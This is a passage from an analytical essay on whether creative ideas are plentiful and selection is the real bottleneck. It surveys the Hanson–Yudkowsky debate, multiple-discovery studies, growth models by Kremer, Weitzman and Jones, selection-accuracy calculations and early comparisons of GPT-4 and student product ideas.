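4. People suggest far more changes than anyone has the resources to pursue, and the surplus is greatest for big ideas.
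5. Society lacks ways to focus people on important issues, pick out the most promising ideas and tell the right people about them.

Hanson adds that striving for creativity can do harm. People who want credit neglect other people's good ideas, or they back fashionable ideas without doing the work to make them succeed.

The conclusion rests mainly on the surplus of ideas, but the 100-day project showed that better ideas can still have value when ordinary ones are plentiful. Someone also has to invent new ways of choosing among ideas. Hanson himself is known for proposing one, which is to use betting markets to judge policies. Few organizations have adopted it, which is at least consistent with his view of what happens to big ideas.

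### From office suggestions to AI

Hanson had applied similar reasoning to AI years before the essay. In a mailing-list exchange preserved in Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Re: Singularity* (1998), he argued that if most progress in AI came from half a dozen big insights, someone could write them all on one page, and anyone who understood the page would be nearly as good an AI programmer as anybody else. Since that is far from true, he concluded that the field depends on many little insights that take years to absorb. Yudkowsky, who has long argued that self-improving AI is likely and dangerous, replied with a finding from evolutionary biology that challenged the theory that species adapt only through many tiny mutations.

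Hanson and Yudkowsky debated at length on Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, in 2008 and in person in 2011. They disagreed about whether a single AI project could improve itself so quickly that it would overtake the rest of the world within weeks. That would require powerful insights into thinking in general, each making the next easier to find. In his summary, *Debating Yudkowsky*, Hanson replied that most of the value of innovation comes from many small improvements, and that the rare innovations with a wide scope usually need many small ones to support them. Intelligence has an extremely wide scope, so he expected it to improve piece by piece.

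Hanson came closest to the abundance argument in a review of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, also on Overcoming Bias. He wrote that hardware advances seem to drive most software innovation, "instead of innovator creativity", because good ideas are already available but can't be used until hardware is cheap enough to run them. If so, an AI system that proposed new algorithms would add to a backlog of unused ideas. But in both texts Hanson was disputing the scenario in which one project takes over, and in the review he still allowed, as he had in 2006, that smarter machines might greatly raise economic growth.

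Yudkowsky objected that economic models treat AIs as faster or more numerous people, when an AI could also enlarge its own brain and redesign its own software. The objection appears in a comment on one of Hanson's posts, collected with Yudkowsky's *True Sources of Disagreement*. Hanson answered that economists have detailed models of how products improve, and that a mind could be one of those products. He thought they really disagreed about how easy the parts of a mind are to improve, and how much those improvements would raise its productivity. The dispute about creativity is the same, since a machine that had the same ideas as people would add to the surplus of ideas, while one with much better judgement of which ideas to pursue would help to reduce it.

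Eli Lehrer, who heads the R Street Institute, a think tank in Washington, starts from the same premise as Hanson and is optimistic about AI. In *AI Won't Replace Human Creativity. It Will Unleash It*, Lehrer (2026) writes that the bottleneck in creativity has usually been carrying out ideas and rarely generating them. The Romans understood basic principles of steam power but lacked the materials and the economic incentives to build useful engines. Inventors patented a digital music player in 1979, decades before storage and batteries were good enough to make it practical. Lehrer expects AI to help most with carrying out ideas, by letting people with little training build software and test designs.

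His list of late inventions also includes the rolling suitcase with a retractable handle, which is less than fifty years old. It needed no new material, so either nobody had thought of it or nobody had managed to sell it. Bernard Sadow, who patented an earlier wheeled suitcase in 1972, recalled that one department store after another turned him down before Macy's placed an order. Those rejections support Hanson's argument about selection. But travellers had been carrying heavy bags through railway stations for a century by then, so even a simple and valuable idea can take a long time to reach someone determined to pursue it.

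### Deutsch on universal minds

Yudkowsky's reply depends on machines being able to have better minds than ours. The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of the theory of quantum computing, thinks that in one important sense they can't.

A computer is universal if it can carry out any computation that any other computer can, given enough time and memory. *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (Deutsch, 2019) holds that all thinking is computation and that the human brain is universal. A person could therefore think anything that an artificial general intelligence (AGI, a machine with the full range of human thought) could think, limited only by speed and memory. Deutsch argues that technology can remove those limits too, since people could use the hardware an AGI runs on to speed up their own thought, as they have already used writing and tallying.

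In *David Deutsch*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Deutsch applied this even to mathematical insight. He argued that if some people had a special part of the brain for it, an artificial device could compute the same signals and do the same job for everyone else. Patel doubted that anyone could expand a brain so easily. He also pointed out that more than a fifth of American adults score at the lowest level of a national literacy survey and may be unable to find the expiry date on a driving licence. Deutsch attributed this to what people have learned and want to learn, and compared it to not speaking Mandarin. Whichever of them is right, people do not make equal numbers of discoveries, even if they all share the same capacity in principle.

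Participants in an online discussion, *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI*, made the related objection that a truly universal computer needs unlimited memory, which people don't have. A theory too large to hold in mind may therefore be out of reach in practice. One participant added that someone who worked through a huge calculation with a pencil would get the right answer without understanding it.

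Deutsch's claim supports the abundance argument less than it first appears to. If he is right, creative machines will differ from people only in speed and memory, and will have no kind of idea that people can't have. But those two differences are most of what supporters of acceleration need for their argument. A researcher who thought a hundred times faster would do a century of thinking in a year, and one with enough memory could have connected Raynaud's syndrome to fish oil without waiting for Swanson to read both literatures.

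Deutsch's account of prehistory is better evidence for Hanson's side. He argues that our ancestors must have had creative minds for hundreds of thousands of years, because children could not otherwise have learned language or copied complex skills. Yet in a typical generation nobody invented anything. Deutsch thinks people used their creativity to imitate their elders faithfully, and that their cultures trained them to dread anything new. If he is right, a large supply of creative minds would be worth very little in a society that suppressed their ideas. However, he infers the suppression mainly from the lack of progress, which the very small population could also explain.

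### Discoveries made more than once

Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace both arrived at the theory of natural selection. Michael Muthukrishna, quoted in LSE's *Our collective genius and why we are all getting smarter* (2016), attributes this to their having read the same books and travelled to islands with diverse wildlife. On this view, an idea is nearly ready once its ingredients are in circulation, and it matters little who combines them.

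*Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), by the sociologist William Ogburn and his colleague Dorothy Thomas, listed 148 such cases, including calculus, the telephone and the discovery of oxygen. In 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton reported on 264 cases that he had studied with Elinor Barber, most with two independent discoverers and a few with as many as nine. He argued that multiple discovery is the normal pattern in science, and that many apparently single discoveries would have been multiple if other researchers had not stopped work when they heard the news. Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, extended the argument to technology in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* (2012). He reviewed the history of famous inventions and concluded that two or more teams had arrived at nearly all of them at about the same time, with lucky accidents as the main exceptions.

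Critics have doubted whether the cases on such lists are really the same discovery. The economist Jacob Schmookler objected in 1966 that compilers grouped distinct inventions under one general name. Two people who each built "a steamboat" may have solved different problems, and perhaps only one of the boats was useful. The lists are also weak evidence for Hanson because their compilers looked for multiple discoveries and did not count single ones, so nobody can work out from them what share of discoveries would have happened anyway. Merton's point about researchers who stopped work is plausible but very hard to test, because it allows him to count almost any single discovery as a multiple one that others abandoned.

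Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science, showed in 1963 that chance could produce much of the pattern. He imagined a thousand blindfolded people each reaching for one of a thousand ripe apples. Several hands would land on some apples and none on others.

| Independent discoverers | Merton's cases | Apples in Price's model |
|---|---|---|
| None | unknown | 368 |
| One | not counted | 368 |
| Two | 179 | 184 |
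| Three | 51 | 61 |
| Four | 17 | 15 |
| Five | 6 | 3 |
| Six or more | 11 | 1 |

The model is roughly right for discoveries with two to four claimants but fails for those with six or more. Price chose its numbers to fit the data, and he assumed that every apple was equally easy to reach. Even so, his model shows that many discoveries can be made more than once while many others are missed. Nobody reaches 368 of the thousand apples, and another 368 each depend on a single person.

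It also gives a rough idea of what extra searchers would add. Doubling their number would raise the harvest from 632 apples to 865. Ten times as many searchers would pick nearly all thousand, about 1.6 times the original harvest. After that, the harvest would depend on how fast new apples ripened, so the speed-up would happen only once, unless picking some apples makes others ripen sooner.

Merton thought genius mattered even though multiple discovery was common. He and Barber went through about 400 of Lord Kelvin's papers and found at least 32 discoveries that other scientists, some thirty in all, had also made. In his account, a genius does the work of many lesser scientists. If so, removing Kelvin would have delayed physics without stopping it, and a machine that was equal to Kelvin and easy to copy would lead to many discoveries sooner.

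The value of having an idea sooner depends on what people do with it. Darwin worked out natural selection about twenty years before Wallace, but he still hadn't published it when Wallace's manuscript arrived in 1858, so the world gained little from his having it first.

### Small improvements and large insights

Evidence from industry and anthropology supports Hanson's claim about small changes. When Samuel Hollander studied DuPont's rayon plants in the 1960s, he found that minor technical changes had together cut costs more than major ones had. According to *The cultural evolution of technology*, even in the simplest foraging societies, essential tools are usually beyond what any individual could invent, and populations develop them over many generations.

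In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a 2019 interview, Hanson offered two more pieces of evidence. The performance of the best locomotive of the day has risen fairly smoothly since about 1800, and the biggest jumps make up a small part of the total improvement. The few most-cited academic papers, in his account, also receive a relatively small fraction of all citations. He also put human-level AI at least a century away, a forecast that few people in the field would make today, but his evidence about past innovation does not depend on it.

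The citation evidence is weaker than he suggests, because other measures of value are very uneven. In 2000, F. M. Scherer and Dietmar Harhoff compared several collections of patents and new ventures and found that the top tenth accounted for between 48% and 93% of the total returns. A smooth record for locomotives could also hide unequal contributions, since many of the small improvements built on a large one. Similarly, engineers could improve rayon plants only after chemists had invented rayon.

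Hanson's dismissal of admired intellectual insights has the same problem. He is probably right about fashion and music, at least as sources of growth, but the evidence on science supports him less. In a 2017 study, Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones traced citations between patents and research papers and found that 61% of the patents led back to at least one paper, directly or through other patents. A citation does not prove that the invention needed the paper, but it would be odd if so much technology were connected to research that contributed almost nothing.

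### Three thousand raw ideas

In their 1997 article *3,000 Raw Ideas = 1 Commercial Success!*, Greg Stevens and James Burley combined published figures on company projects, patents and venture capital to estimate how many ideas survive each step towards a substantially new industrial product.

| Step | Number remaining | Share that survived from the step before |
|---|---|---|
| Raw ideas, mostly unwritten | 3,000 | |
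| Ideas that someone submits or tries out briefly | 300 | 10% |
| Small projects | 125 | 42% |
| Early developments | 9 | 7% |
| Major developments | 4 | 44% |
| Product launches | 1.7 | 43% |
| Commercial success | 1 | 59% |

People drop 2,875 of the 3,000 ideas before running even a small project, much as Hanson describes. The 3,000 figure is the least reliable, because companies keep no records of ideas that nobody writes down and the total depends on what counts as an idea. The later figures come from different kinds of sources, so the table does not follow a single group of 3,000 ideas.

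Better-developed proposals are also in surplus. In most recent years the US National Institutes of Health have funded only about a fifth of the research projects proposed to them. Each proposal took a trained person weeks to write, and reviewers often think well of many that the agency cannot afford. Becker's claim that creativity is everywhere also concerns ideas that at least look plausible, since he points out that people do not normally call an idea creative if it seems silly or unworkable. The economist Martin Weitzman built a growth model around a similar surplus, and the mathematician Terence Tao has remarked on how easy it has become to produce ideas in his own field.

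None of this shows that excellent ideas are plentiful. A ratio of 3,000 to one could mean that the company had plenty of good ideas and could afford to develop only one, in which case more ideas would be useless. It could equally mean that only one or two of the 3,000 were any good, in which case a source of better ideas, or a better way of recognizing them, would be very valuable. The survival figures fit both readings because they do not record how the rejected ideas would have turned out.

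### More people and faster progress

If people already supplied more than enough creativity, population growth should not have sped up innovation by adding ideas. The economist Michael Kremer tested the opposite view in a 1993 paper covering a million years of population history. He assumed that each person has the same small chance of inventing something and that everyone can then use the invention. Twice as many people would then produce twice as many inventions a year. For most of history, better technology made populations larger rather than richer, so Kremer could use population growth as a measure of technical progress. His model therefore predicts that population grows faster the larger it is.

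The estimates broadly fit this until the second half of the twentieth century. Around the year 1, the world had about 170 million people, and the population was growing by roughly 0.06% a year. By 1900 there were about 1.6 billion people and growth was about 0.5% a year, so both the population and its growth rate were almost ten times as high. The fit is looser in between, with long periods of stagnation, and the early figures are educated guesses.

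Kremer's other test used geography. Rising seas separated several regions at the end of the last ice age, around 10,000 BC. By 1500, the largest region, made up of Europe, Asia and Africa, had the most advanced technology and the densest population. The Americas came next, then Australia, then Tasmania. The inhabitants of tiny Flinders Island had died out long before. This order matches his prediction, but there are only five regions. They also differed in other ways, such as which plants and animals people could domesticate.

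Prehistory's small population would explain why innovation was so slow for so long without the relentless oppression that Deutsch describes. With a few million people on Earth and little contact between groups, inventions would have been rare even if everyone had been free to innovate. Deutsch accepts that population helps but denies that it has ever been the biggest factor, citing ancient Athens, which outdid far larger societies. By contrast, Holden Karnofsky, in *Why it matters if "ideas get harder to find"*, advises anyone who wants more innovation to think about population rather than recreating the culture of some golden age.

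Kremer's results are some evidence against the abundance argument, but they do not refute it, because an extra person not only has ideas but can also try them out, build things, buy things and pass on what works. Kremer's data cannot separate these contributions. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich (2009) models the last of these, comparing the effect of individual inventiveness with that of cultural interconnectedness, meaning how many other people each person can learn from. More connections let a good technique spread before it is lost, even if nobody becomes more inventive.

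In *What Will Be Fifth Meta-Innovation?*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson lists four sudden jumps in the rate of innovation, which came with natural selection, human culture, farming and industry. He thinks each jump came from a better way of spreading innovations rather than creating them. After culture arose, the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years. Farming cut that to about a thousand years, and industry to about fifteen. Writing and electronic computers did not visibly change the growth rate at the time. Hanson expects another jump within about 150 years, to a doubling time of weeks or months, and guesses that it too will come from faster spreading.

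He admits that the causes of the later jumps are uncertain. His best guess for the jump to industry is the rise of networks of scientific experts, but they created knowledge as well as sharing it. One of his readers made a similar objection about natural selection, which produces new variants as it copies old ones. Theoretical work by Stefano Ghirlanda and his colleagues, described in Evolving Thoughts' *On innovation* (2012), also counts against him. They concluded that passing culture on cannot by itself make the amount of culture grow exponentially. In their models, that happens only if culture also makes people more creative. The acceleration argument depends on this feedback, but a model can show only that the feedback would be sufficient, not that AI would provide it.

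### Talent that goes unused

Population studies count people, so they provide little evidence about whether unusually good ideas depend on unusual people. Studies of individual inventors and scientists provide more direct evidence.

In a 2019 paper, Alex Bell, Raj Chetty and colleagues linked 1.2 million American inventors to tax records. Children with parents in the richest 1% were ten times as likely to become inventors as children from families with below-average incomes. Differences in ability, as measured by mathematics scores at about age eight, explained less than a third of the gap. Children who grew up near inventors in a particular technology were more likely to patent in it themselves, which suggests that seeing somebody invent matters. If women, minorities and children from poorer families invented at the rate of white men from well-off families, the country would have four times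 as many inventors.

These findings suggest that many potential inventors never become inventors. They do not show how much innovation would increase if those people did, because the estimate counts inventors rather than measuring the value of their inventions, and many patents are worth nothing. Inventors also do far more than have ideas. Hanson could fairly reply that if a society overlooks most of its talent, its problem is how it selects people.

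Ruchir Agarwal and Patrick Gaule (2020) studied a more exceptional group, teenagers who had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad between 1981 and 2000. Each extra point scored, out of 42, was associated with about 2.6% more mathematical publications later and 4.5% more citations. So even among the world's best young mathematicians, ability still mattered. Competitors from low-income countries later published 34% less than equally high scorers from rich countries and received 56% fewer citations. In mathematics, at least, other mathematicians do not seem to have filled the gap between top performers and the next best. But the study measures research output rather than innovation, and Olympiad problems test the ability to solve problems posed by someone else.

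It is harder to tell whether anyone else would have had a star's ideas. In a 2010 paper, Pierre Azoulay and colleagues studied what happened after 112 eminent life scientists died unexpectedly. They compared the stars' co-authors with similar scientists whose star collaborator was still alive. The co-authors' output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5% to 8% and did not recover. It fell more for those who worked on similar topics to the star than for those who worked nearby, so the researchers concluded that the co-authors had lost a source of ideas as well as a helpful colleague.

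Azoulay's team published a study in 2019 of how whole subfields changed after 452 star scientists died. The star's collaborators published much less in the subfield afterwards, but scientists who had never worked with the star published about 8% more, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. Many of these scientists were newcomers to the subfield. They had already been capable of excellent work there, and the researchers think the star's dominance had discouraged them from trying.

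## How much a larger supply of ideas is worth

Counts of rejected ideas and studies of star scientists don't show how much one more idea would be worth. That depends on how many ideas people already have, how much those ideas differ in quality, and how well people can pick out the good ones. Economists have modelled this by treating new ideas either as combinations of old ones or as random draws.

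### Ideas as pairs of older ideas

*Recombinant Growth* (Weitzman, 1998) compares research to an agricultural station that cross-pollinates plant varieties to breed better ones. Each new variety can then be crossed with others. In the same way, once Edison had a working lamp, other inventors could combine it with something else to make a headlight or a desk lamp.

*Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, an essay on Clancy's site New Things Under the Sun, illustrates the process with invented numbers. A stock of 100 ideas contains 4,950 possible pairs. If researchers test them all and 1% prove useful, they add 49 ideas. The new stock of 149 contains 11,026 pairs, of which 6,076 are untested. The table continues the calculation, rounding down.

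| Round | Ideas at the start | Untested pairs | Useful new ideas (1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 4,950 | 49 |
| 2 | 149 | 6,076 | 60 |
| 3 | 209 | 10,710 | 107 |
| 4 | 316 | 28,034 | 280 |
| 5 | 596 | 127,540 | 1,275 |
| 6 | 1,871 | 1.57 million | 15,720 |
| 7 | 17,591 | 153 million | 1.53 million |

The stock grows by 40% to 50% in each of the first three rounds, triples in the fifth and grows almost ninetyfold in the seventh.

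The tests cost money, however. At $1 million each, the entire US output of 2020, $21 trillion, would pay for 21 million tests. Round six would cost about $1.6 trillion, which is affordable if a round takes a year, but round seven would cost $153 trillion. From then on there are always more pairs than anyone can test, so progress depends on the research budget. That budget can grow only as fast as the economy, and growth settles at a steady rate. Weitzman concluded that the ultimate limit to growth lies less in generating new ideas than in processing them into usable form.

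This is the abundance argument in mathematical form, and it also shows the argument's limit. With 21 million tests a year, doubling the number of untested pairs adds no discoveries. A higher success rate still helps, as it did in the 100-day project. Raising the share of tested pairs that prove useful from 1% to 2% doubles discoveries from 210,000 to 420,000 a year, as doubling the research budget would.

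The steady growth depends on the share of useful pairs staying constant, and there is no strong reason to expect that. In alternatives that Weitzman worked through, growth can stop altogether if ideas become harder to combine as they accumulate, or accelerate without limit if they become easier to combine. He also noted that a long period of slow growth followed by an explosion looks rather like economic history. If that pattern is right, the steady growth of the past century belongs to the phase in which budgets set the limit. But Kremer's population model also fits much of this history, so the resemblance is weak evidence for either model.

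### When only the best idea counts

Weitzman's model counts every useful idea as an addition to the stock, but a new idea often replaces an old one. The light bulb was valuable mainly because it was better than a candle, and much less because it gave people a second source of light. In 1997 the economist Samuel Kortum modelled research this way. In his model, each new idea is a random draw from a distribution of quality, and people use only the best draw so far.

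*Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2022) proves that after *K* ideas have been drawn at random, the chance that the next one beats all the others is about 1/*K*, whatever the distribution. The 101st idea therefore has about a 1% chance of being the new best, and the 10,001st about a 0.01% chance. The likely size of the improvement depends on the distribution's upper tail, meaning how common exceptionally good ideas are.

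| Distribution of quality | How the best of *K* ideas grows | Best of 10,000 compared with best of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | with the square root of log *K* | 1.5 times |
| Exponential | with log *K* | 1.9 times |
| Lognormal | faster than any power of log *K* | about 3.8 times |
| Pareto, exponent 2 | with the square root of *K* | 10 times |

The normal distribution is the bell curve, and the table measures its values from the average. In the lognormal distribution, the logarithm of quality follows a bell curve, here with a standard deviation of 1. The Pareto distribution with exponent 2 has a heavy tail, where doubling the quality threshold cuts the number of ideas that reach it to a quarter.

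Kortum found that steady growth required a Pareto tail and a number of draws that grew at a steady rate. Productivity then grows at the growth rate of draws divided by the tail's exponent. If researchers make 4% more draws each year and the exponent is 2, productivity grows by 2% a year. With a thin tail, such as the normal distribution's, the same growth in draws makes productivity grow more and more slowly.

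Jones avoids this result by bringing back combinations. He treats ideas as recipes. Each of *N* ingredients can be in or out, so there are 2^*N* possible recipes, and each additional ingredient doubles the number. Jones repeats a story that the economist George Akerlof objected that most combinations would be like chicken ice cream. In this model bad recipes do no harm, since people use only the best. Research consists of evaluating recipes, and if the number of ingredients covered grows at a steady rate, the number of recipes grows fast enough to make up for a thin tail. Productivity then grows as fast as the number of ingredients if recipe quality is exponentially distributed, and half as fast if it is normally distributed.

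If the quality of ideas is lognormally distributed, the growth rate itself keeps rising, so innovation accelerates. If the distribution has a tail much thinner than a normal distribution's, growth fades away. The same supply of new recipes can therefore lead to explosive growth, steady growth or near-stagnation, depending on how good the best undiscovered ideas are. Nobody can measure that directly. Jones offers indirect evidence from the yearly number of valuable ideas, which would stay constant with a heavy tail but would have to rise with a thin one, because each idea would be a smaller improvement. The numbers of patents, breakthrough patents and academic papers have all risen substantially, which favours thin tails, although changes in patent law and publishing habits could also have raised the counts.

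A more serious difficulty is that researchers in this model evaluate every recipe. Just 266 ingredients can form about as many recipes as there are atoms in the observable universe. Clancy's essay considers the case where each evaluation has a cost and quality is normally distributed. When the best existing technology is only average, half of new combinations improve on it. When it is one standard deviation above average, about one in six do, and at five standard deviations, fewer than one in three million do. Research budgets can't keep up with the growing number of evaluations needed for each improvement, so progress would slow down.

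Jones's steady growth therefore requires people to sort through the possibilities with almost no effort and work only on the promising ones. The essay compares this with the French mathematician Henri Poincaré's description of his own work, in which useless combinations never entered his mind. Poincaré may have been right about himself, but few people sort ideas that well.

### Choosing with an unreliable score

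Most organizations choose ideas by a score, such as a reviewer's rating or a sales forecast. Selection accuracy is the correlation between an idea's score before testing and how good the idea proves to be. It is 1 if the score is perfect and 0 if it is no better than choosing at random.

Suppose quality is normally distributed and measured in standard deviations above the average. The best of 100 ideas then averages 2.51, and the best of 10,000 averages 3.85. But people see only the scores, which depend partly on quality and partly on luck. The expected quality of the highest-scoring idea is therefore its score multiplied by the selection accuracy. At an accuracy of 0.3, the highest-scoring of 100 ideas has an expected quality of 0.3 × 2.51, or 0.75.

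| Number of ideas | Accuracy 0.3 | Accuracy 0.6 | Accuracy 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.46 | 0.92 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 0.75 | 1.50 | 2.51 |
| 10,000 | 1.16 | 2.31 | 3.85 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.46 | 2.92 | 4.86 |

Increasing the number of ideas from 100 to 10,000 raises the result from 0.75 to 1.16. Doubling the accuracy instead, with the original 100 ideas, raises it to 1.5, slightly better than choosing from a million ideas at the old accuracy.

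Doubling accuracy may also take less work than it sounds. If one rater's scores have an accuracy of 0.3 and different raters make independent mistakes, the average of six raters has an accuracy of about 0.6. Having six people rate the same 100 ideas takes 600 ratings, and it gives a better result than rating 10,000 ideas once each. In practice the gain would be smaller, because raters with the same training tend to make the same mistakes.

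So far the team has tested only one idea. The comparison changes if it can test ten and keep the best.

| Supply and accuracy | One test | Ten tests |
|---|---|---|
| 100 ideas, accuracy 0.3 | 0.75 | 2.0 |
| 10,000 ideas, accuracy 0.3 | 1.16 | 2.5 |
| 100 ideas, accuracy 0.6 | 1.50 | 2.3 |
| 10,000 ideas, accuracy 0.6 | 2.31 | 3.3 |

With ten tests, having a hundred times as many ideas helps somewhat more than doubling the scoring accuracy, because the tests correct many of the mistakes in the scores. But a team that tested all 100 of its original ideas would also reach 2.5, so ten times as many tests help about as much as a hundred times as many ideas.

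The gains in these tables are all larger if the quality of ideas has a heavy tail. Suppose quality is lognormal, so that each standard deviation multiplies an idea's value by about 2.7. With one test and an accuracy of 0.3, having a hundred times more ideas typically makes the chosen idea worth 1.5 times as much, and doubling the accuracy makes it worth 2.1 times as much. Doubling the accuracy still helps more, but a 50% gain from more ideas matters too. Where testing is so cheap that people can try every idea, accuracy is in effect 1. The abundance argument fails in that case, because the best of 10,000 ideas is worth nearly four times the best of 100, or ten times with the Pareto tail.

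Raising the average quality of ideas can matter more than increasing their number. If ideas from a new source average one standard deviation better, a random idea from it is on average as good as the best-looking of 1,000 ordinary ideas judged with an accuracy of 0.3. At that accuracy, the best-looking of 100 ideas from the new source would average 1.75 standard deviations above the ordinary mean. Doubling the spread of quality without changing the accuracy has the same effect as doubling the accuracy.

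Bolder ideas may vary more in quality but be worse on average. Suppose the spread doubles and the average falls by one standard deviation. At a selection accuracy of 0.3, the value of the best-looking of 100 ideas drops from 0.75 to 0.5 standard deviations above the original average. With perfect selection, it rises from 2.5 to 4. Bolder ideas therefore help only people who can recognize the good ones. All these figures assume that the ideas are distinct. LLMs often produce near-duplicates, which add much less.

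### How well people choose

The calculation uses the number of ideas, their average quality, the spread in their quality and the accuracy of selection. Karan Girotra, Christian Terwiesch and Karl Ulrich organized a 2010 study around the same four quantities, because companies want a few excellent ideas and earlier research had mostly counted ideas or averaged their quality. They asked groups of students to propose new products, either working together throughout or working alone first and then meeting. The groups that started alone produced more and better ideas and were better at recognizing their best ones, although both kinds of group were poor at this. Building on other people's suggestions, a standard rule of brainstorming, did not increase the number or quality of ideas.

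Kornish and Ulrich (2014) asked whether the quality of a raw idea affects how well the finished product sells. They used data from Quirky, a company that developed household products from ideas submitted online, and compared sales with consumers' and experts' ratings of the original descriptions. Products whose ideas were rated one standard deviation higher sold at a rate about 50% higher, which is evidence against the view that success depends only on execution. Consumers' ratings predicted sales better than experts' did, and a panel of about twenty consumers was enough for reliable results. Quirky had already chosen these products for development, so the study doesn't show how the ideas it rejected would have sold.

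Studies of research funding have the same limitation. Danielle Li and Leila Agha (2015) examined more than 130,000 grants from the US National Institutes of Health. Among funded projects, those with review scores one standard deviation worse had 15% fewer citations and 14% fewer patents that built on the work, after controlling for the applicants' past record. Ferric Fang and colleagues reanalysed the data in 2016, looking only at proposals that had scored in the top fifth, and found that scores within that group predicted productivity poorly. Both results can be right, because reviewers may be able to tell strong proposals from weak ones without being able to rank the strong ones. Budgets are so tight that reviewers have to do both, and ranking the strong ones is harder.

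Reviewers also disagree with each other. In 2018 Elizabeth Pier and colleagues had 43 reviewers assess 25 applications using a procedure that closely imitated the Institutes', and found no agreement between people who had read the same application. If reviewers' errors are mostly independent, adding reviewers would help a lot. It would help less with a bias against novelty that reviewers share. Kevin Boudreau and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned research proposals to evaluators at a medical school and found that the evaluators systematically gave lower scores to highly novel proposals.

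Selectors can miss the best ideas. Kyle Siler and colleagues (2015) followed about a thousand manuscripts submitted to three leading medical journals. Editors and reviewers did reasonably well on average, but the journals rejected the 14 papers that later became the most cited, 12 of them without sending them out for review. If a small share of ideas accounts for most of the value, a few such mistakes can outweigh many correct decisions.

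It also matters who judges the ideas. In a 2016 study, Justin Berg found that circus performers who created acts predicted the success of other people's novel acts better than circus managers did, but were not as good at judging their own. None of these studies measured selection accuracy across the full range of ideas, so the 0.3 in the tables is only an illustration.

### AI as a guide to what to test

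If selection is the weak point, AI might contribute most by predicting which candidates will work. Ajay Agrawal, John McHale and Alexander Oettl have built several models on this premise. Their *Superhuman Science* (2022) treats product innovation in fields such as drug discovery as a costly search with several stages. Their *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery* (2023) gives a simpler version with two steps, predicting and testing.

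In the simpler version, a predictive model estimates each candidate's chance of success. The innovator ranks the candidates by this estimate and tests them in order, stopping at the first success or when the next candidate's chance is too low to justify the cost of a test. Suppose a success is worth 25 times as much as a test costs, so that a test is worth running if its chance of success is at least 4%. (The figures are invented.)

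| | Old predictions | Better predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Chances of the top candidates | 10%, 8%, 6%, 4% | 30%, 15%, 5% |
| Most tests worth running | 4 | 3 |
| Chance of finding a success | 25% | 43% |
| Average number of tests | 3.5 | 2.3 |

The better predictions nearly double the chance of success with a third fewer tests. This gain requires no new candidates, because a better ranking moves the promising ones to the top. The three economists call this step "hypothesis generation", but it is selection among candidates that already exist as points in a known space of designs, such as all the molecules that chemists could make from certain parts.

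Better predictions don't necessarily reduce the number of tests, because they can also reveal more candidates worth testing. Agrawal and colleagues warn that the gains may not appear without significant investment in testing capacity. In their comparison, running tests in parallel saves time but wastes more tests than running them in sequence, because researchers can't stop early when one succeeds. Faster tests help sequential testing more, so research could end up with either slow tests in parallel or fast tests in sequence. They suggest that governments might do a lot of good by helping laboratories move to fast sequential testing.

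Their more recent review of AI in science models scientific output as the product of four productivities: generating questions, generating ideas, generating designs, and testing. Taken literally, this means that doubling any one of them doubles output, however weak the other three are. That is a more generous assumption than the elasticity of 0.5 used earlier, at which the gains from extra creativity soon levelled off. But Agrawal and colleagues define productivity in generating questions as the probability that a team comes up with a question in a given period. A probability cannot exceed 1, so a team that already finds a question 80% of the time could increase its output by at most a quarter through better question generation.

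An earlier paper, *Finding Needles in Haystacks* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2017), models the effect on long-run growth. It assumes that when the world's stock of knowledge is *A*, each researcher has access to *A*^*φ* of it, with *φ* between 0 and 1. If *φ* is 0.5 and there are 10,000 ideas in the world, a researcher can draw on 100 of them, which can form 2^100 combinations. A second number, *θ*, describes how well researchers turn combinations into discoveries. When there are very many combinations, 1% more of them leads to *θ*% more discoveries.

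AI can raise either number. Search tools that find relevant papers raise *φ*, which permanently raises growth. If the number of researchers grows by 1% a year and they never duplicate each other's work, long-run growth is 1% / (1 − *φ*), so raising *φ* from 0.5 to 0.6 raises growth from 2% to 2.5%. Tools that predict which combinations will be valuable raise *θ*, and in this model they raise growth only temporarily. The economists assume that *θ* eventually returns to zero because the number of combinations grows too fast for any search method to keep up.

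Acceleration depends on that assumption. If *θ* stayed even slightly above zero, growth would eventually speed up without limit. Agrawal and colleagues chose the assumption partly to rule this out, since it would break any reasonable growth model. They argue convincingly that no machine could examine every combination, but a search doesn't have to be exhaustive, just as a chemist doesn't examine every molecule. An AI system would only have to get better at ignoring bad combinations as fast as their number grew, and no theorem in these models establishes whether it could.

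## How machine-generated ideas compare with human ones

Since 2023, several teams have given people and LLMs the same creative task and asked judges to rate the results, usually without telling them which came from LLMs. In most of these experiments, the judges read descriptions of untested ideas. A few teams also tested the ideas, and their results look rather different.

### Product ideas

*Ideas Are Dimes A Dozen* (Girotra, Meincke and colleagues, 2023) is an early comparison of product ideas from students and GPT-4. The 200 student ideas were submitted in a product design course at an elite university in 2021, before LLMs were in wide use. Each idea had to be a physical product for college students that could sell for less than $50, such as a high-heeled shoe that converts into something comfortable to walk in. GPT-4 produced 100 ideas from essentially the same brief and another 100 after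 reading seven highly rated student ideas. About 20 college-age people then rated each idea by how likely they were to buy the product.

The average purchase probability was 40.4% for the students' ideas, 46.8% for GPT-4's, and 49.3% for GPT-4's when it was given examples. One person working with GPT-4 could produce about 800 ideas an hour, compared with 20 for a person working alone. If a skilled professional costs $500 an hour, each idea costs about $0.63 with GPT-4 and $25 without it.

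*AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues, 2026) later examined the same ideas more closely and put the figure for GPT-4 without examples slightly lower, at 46.4%. Only 5 of the 40 best-rated ideas came from students, who had supplied half of the 400. Better writing does not seem to explain this, because when GPT-4 rewrote the students' ideas in its own style, new raters liked them about as much as the originals. Raters found GPT-4's ideas a little less novel, scoring them at 36% to 37% on average, against 41% for the students'.

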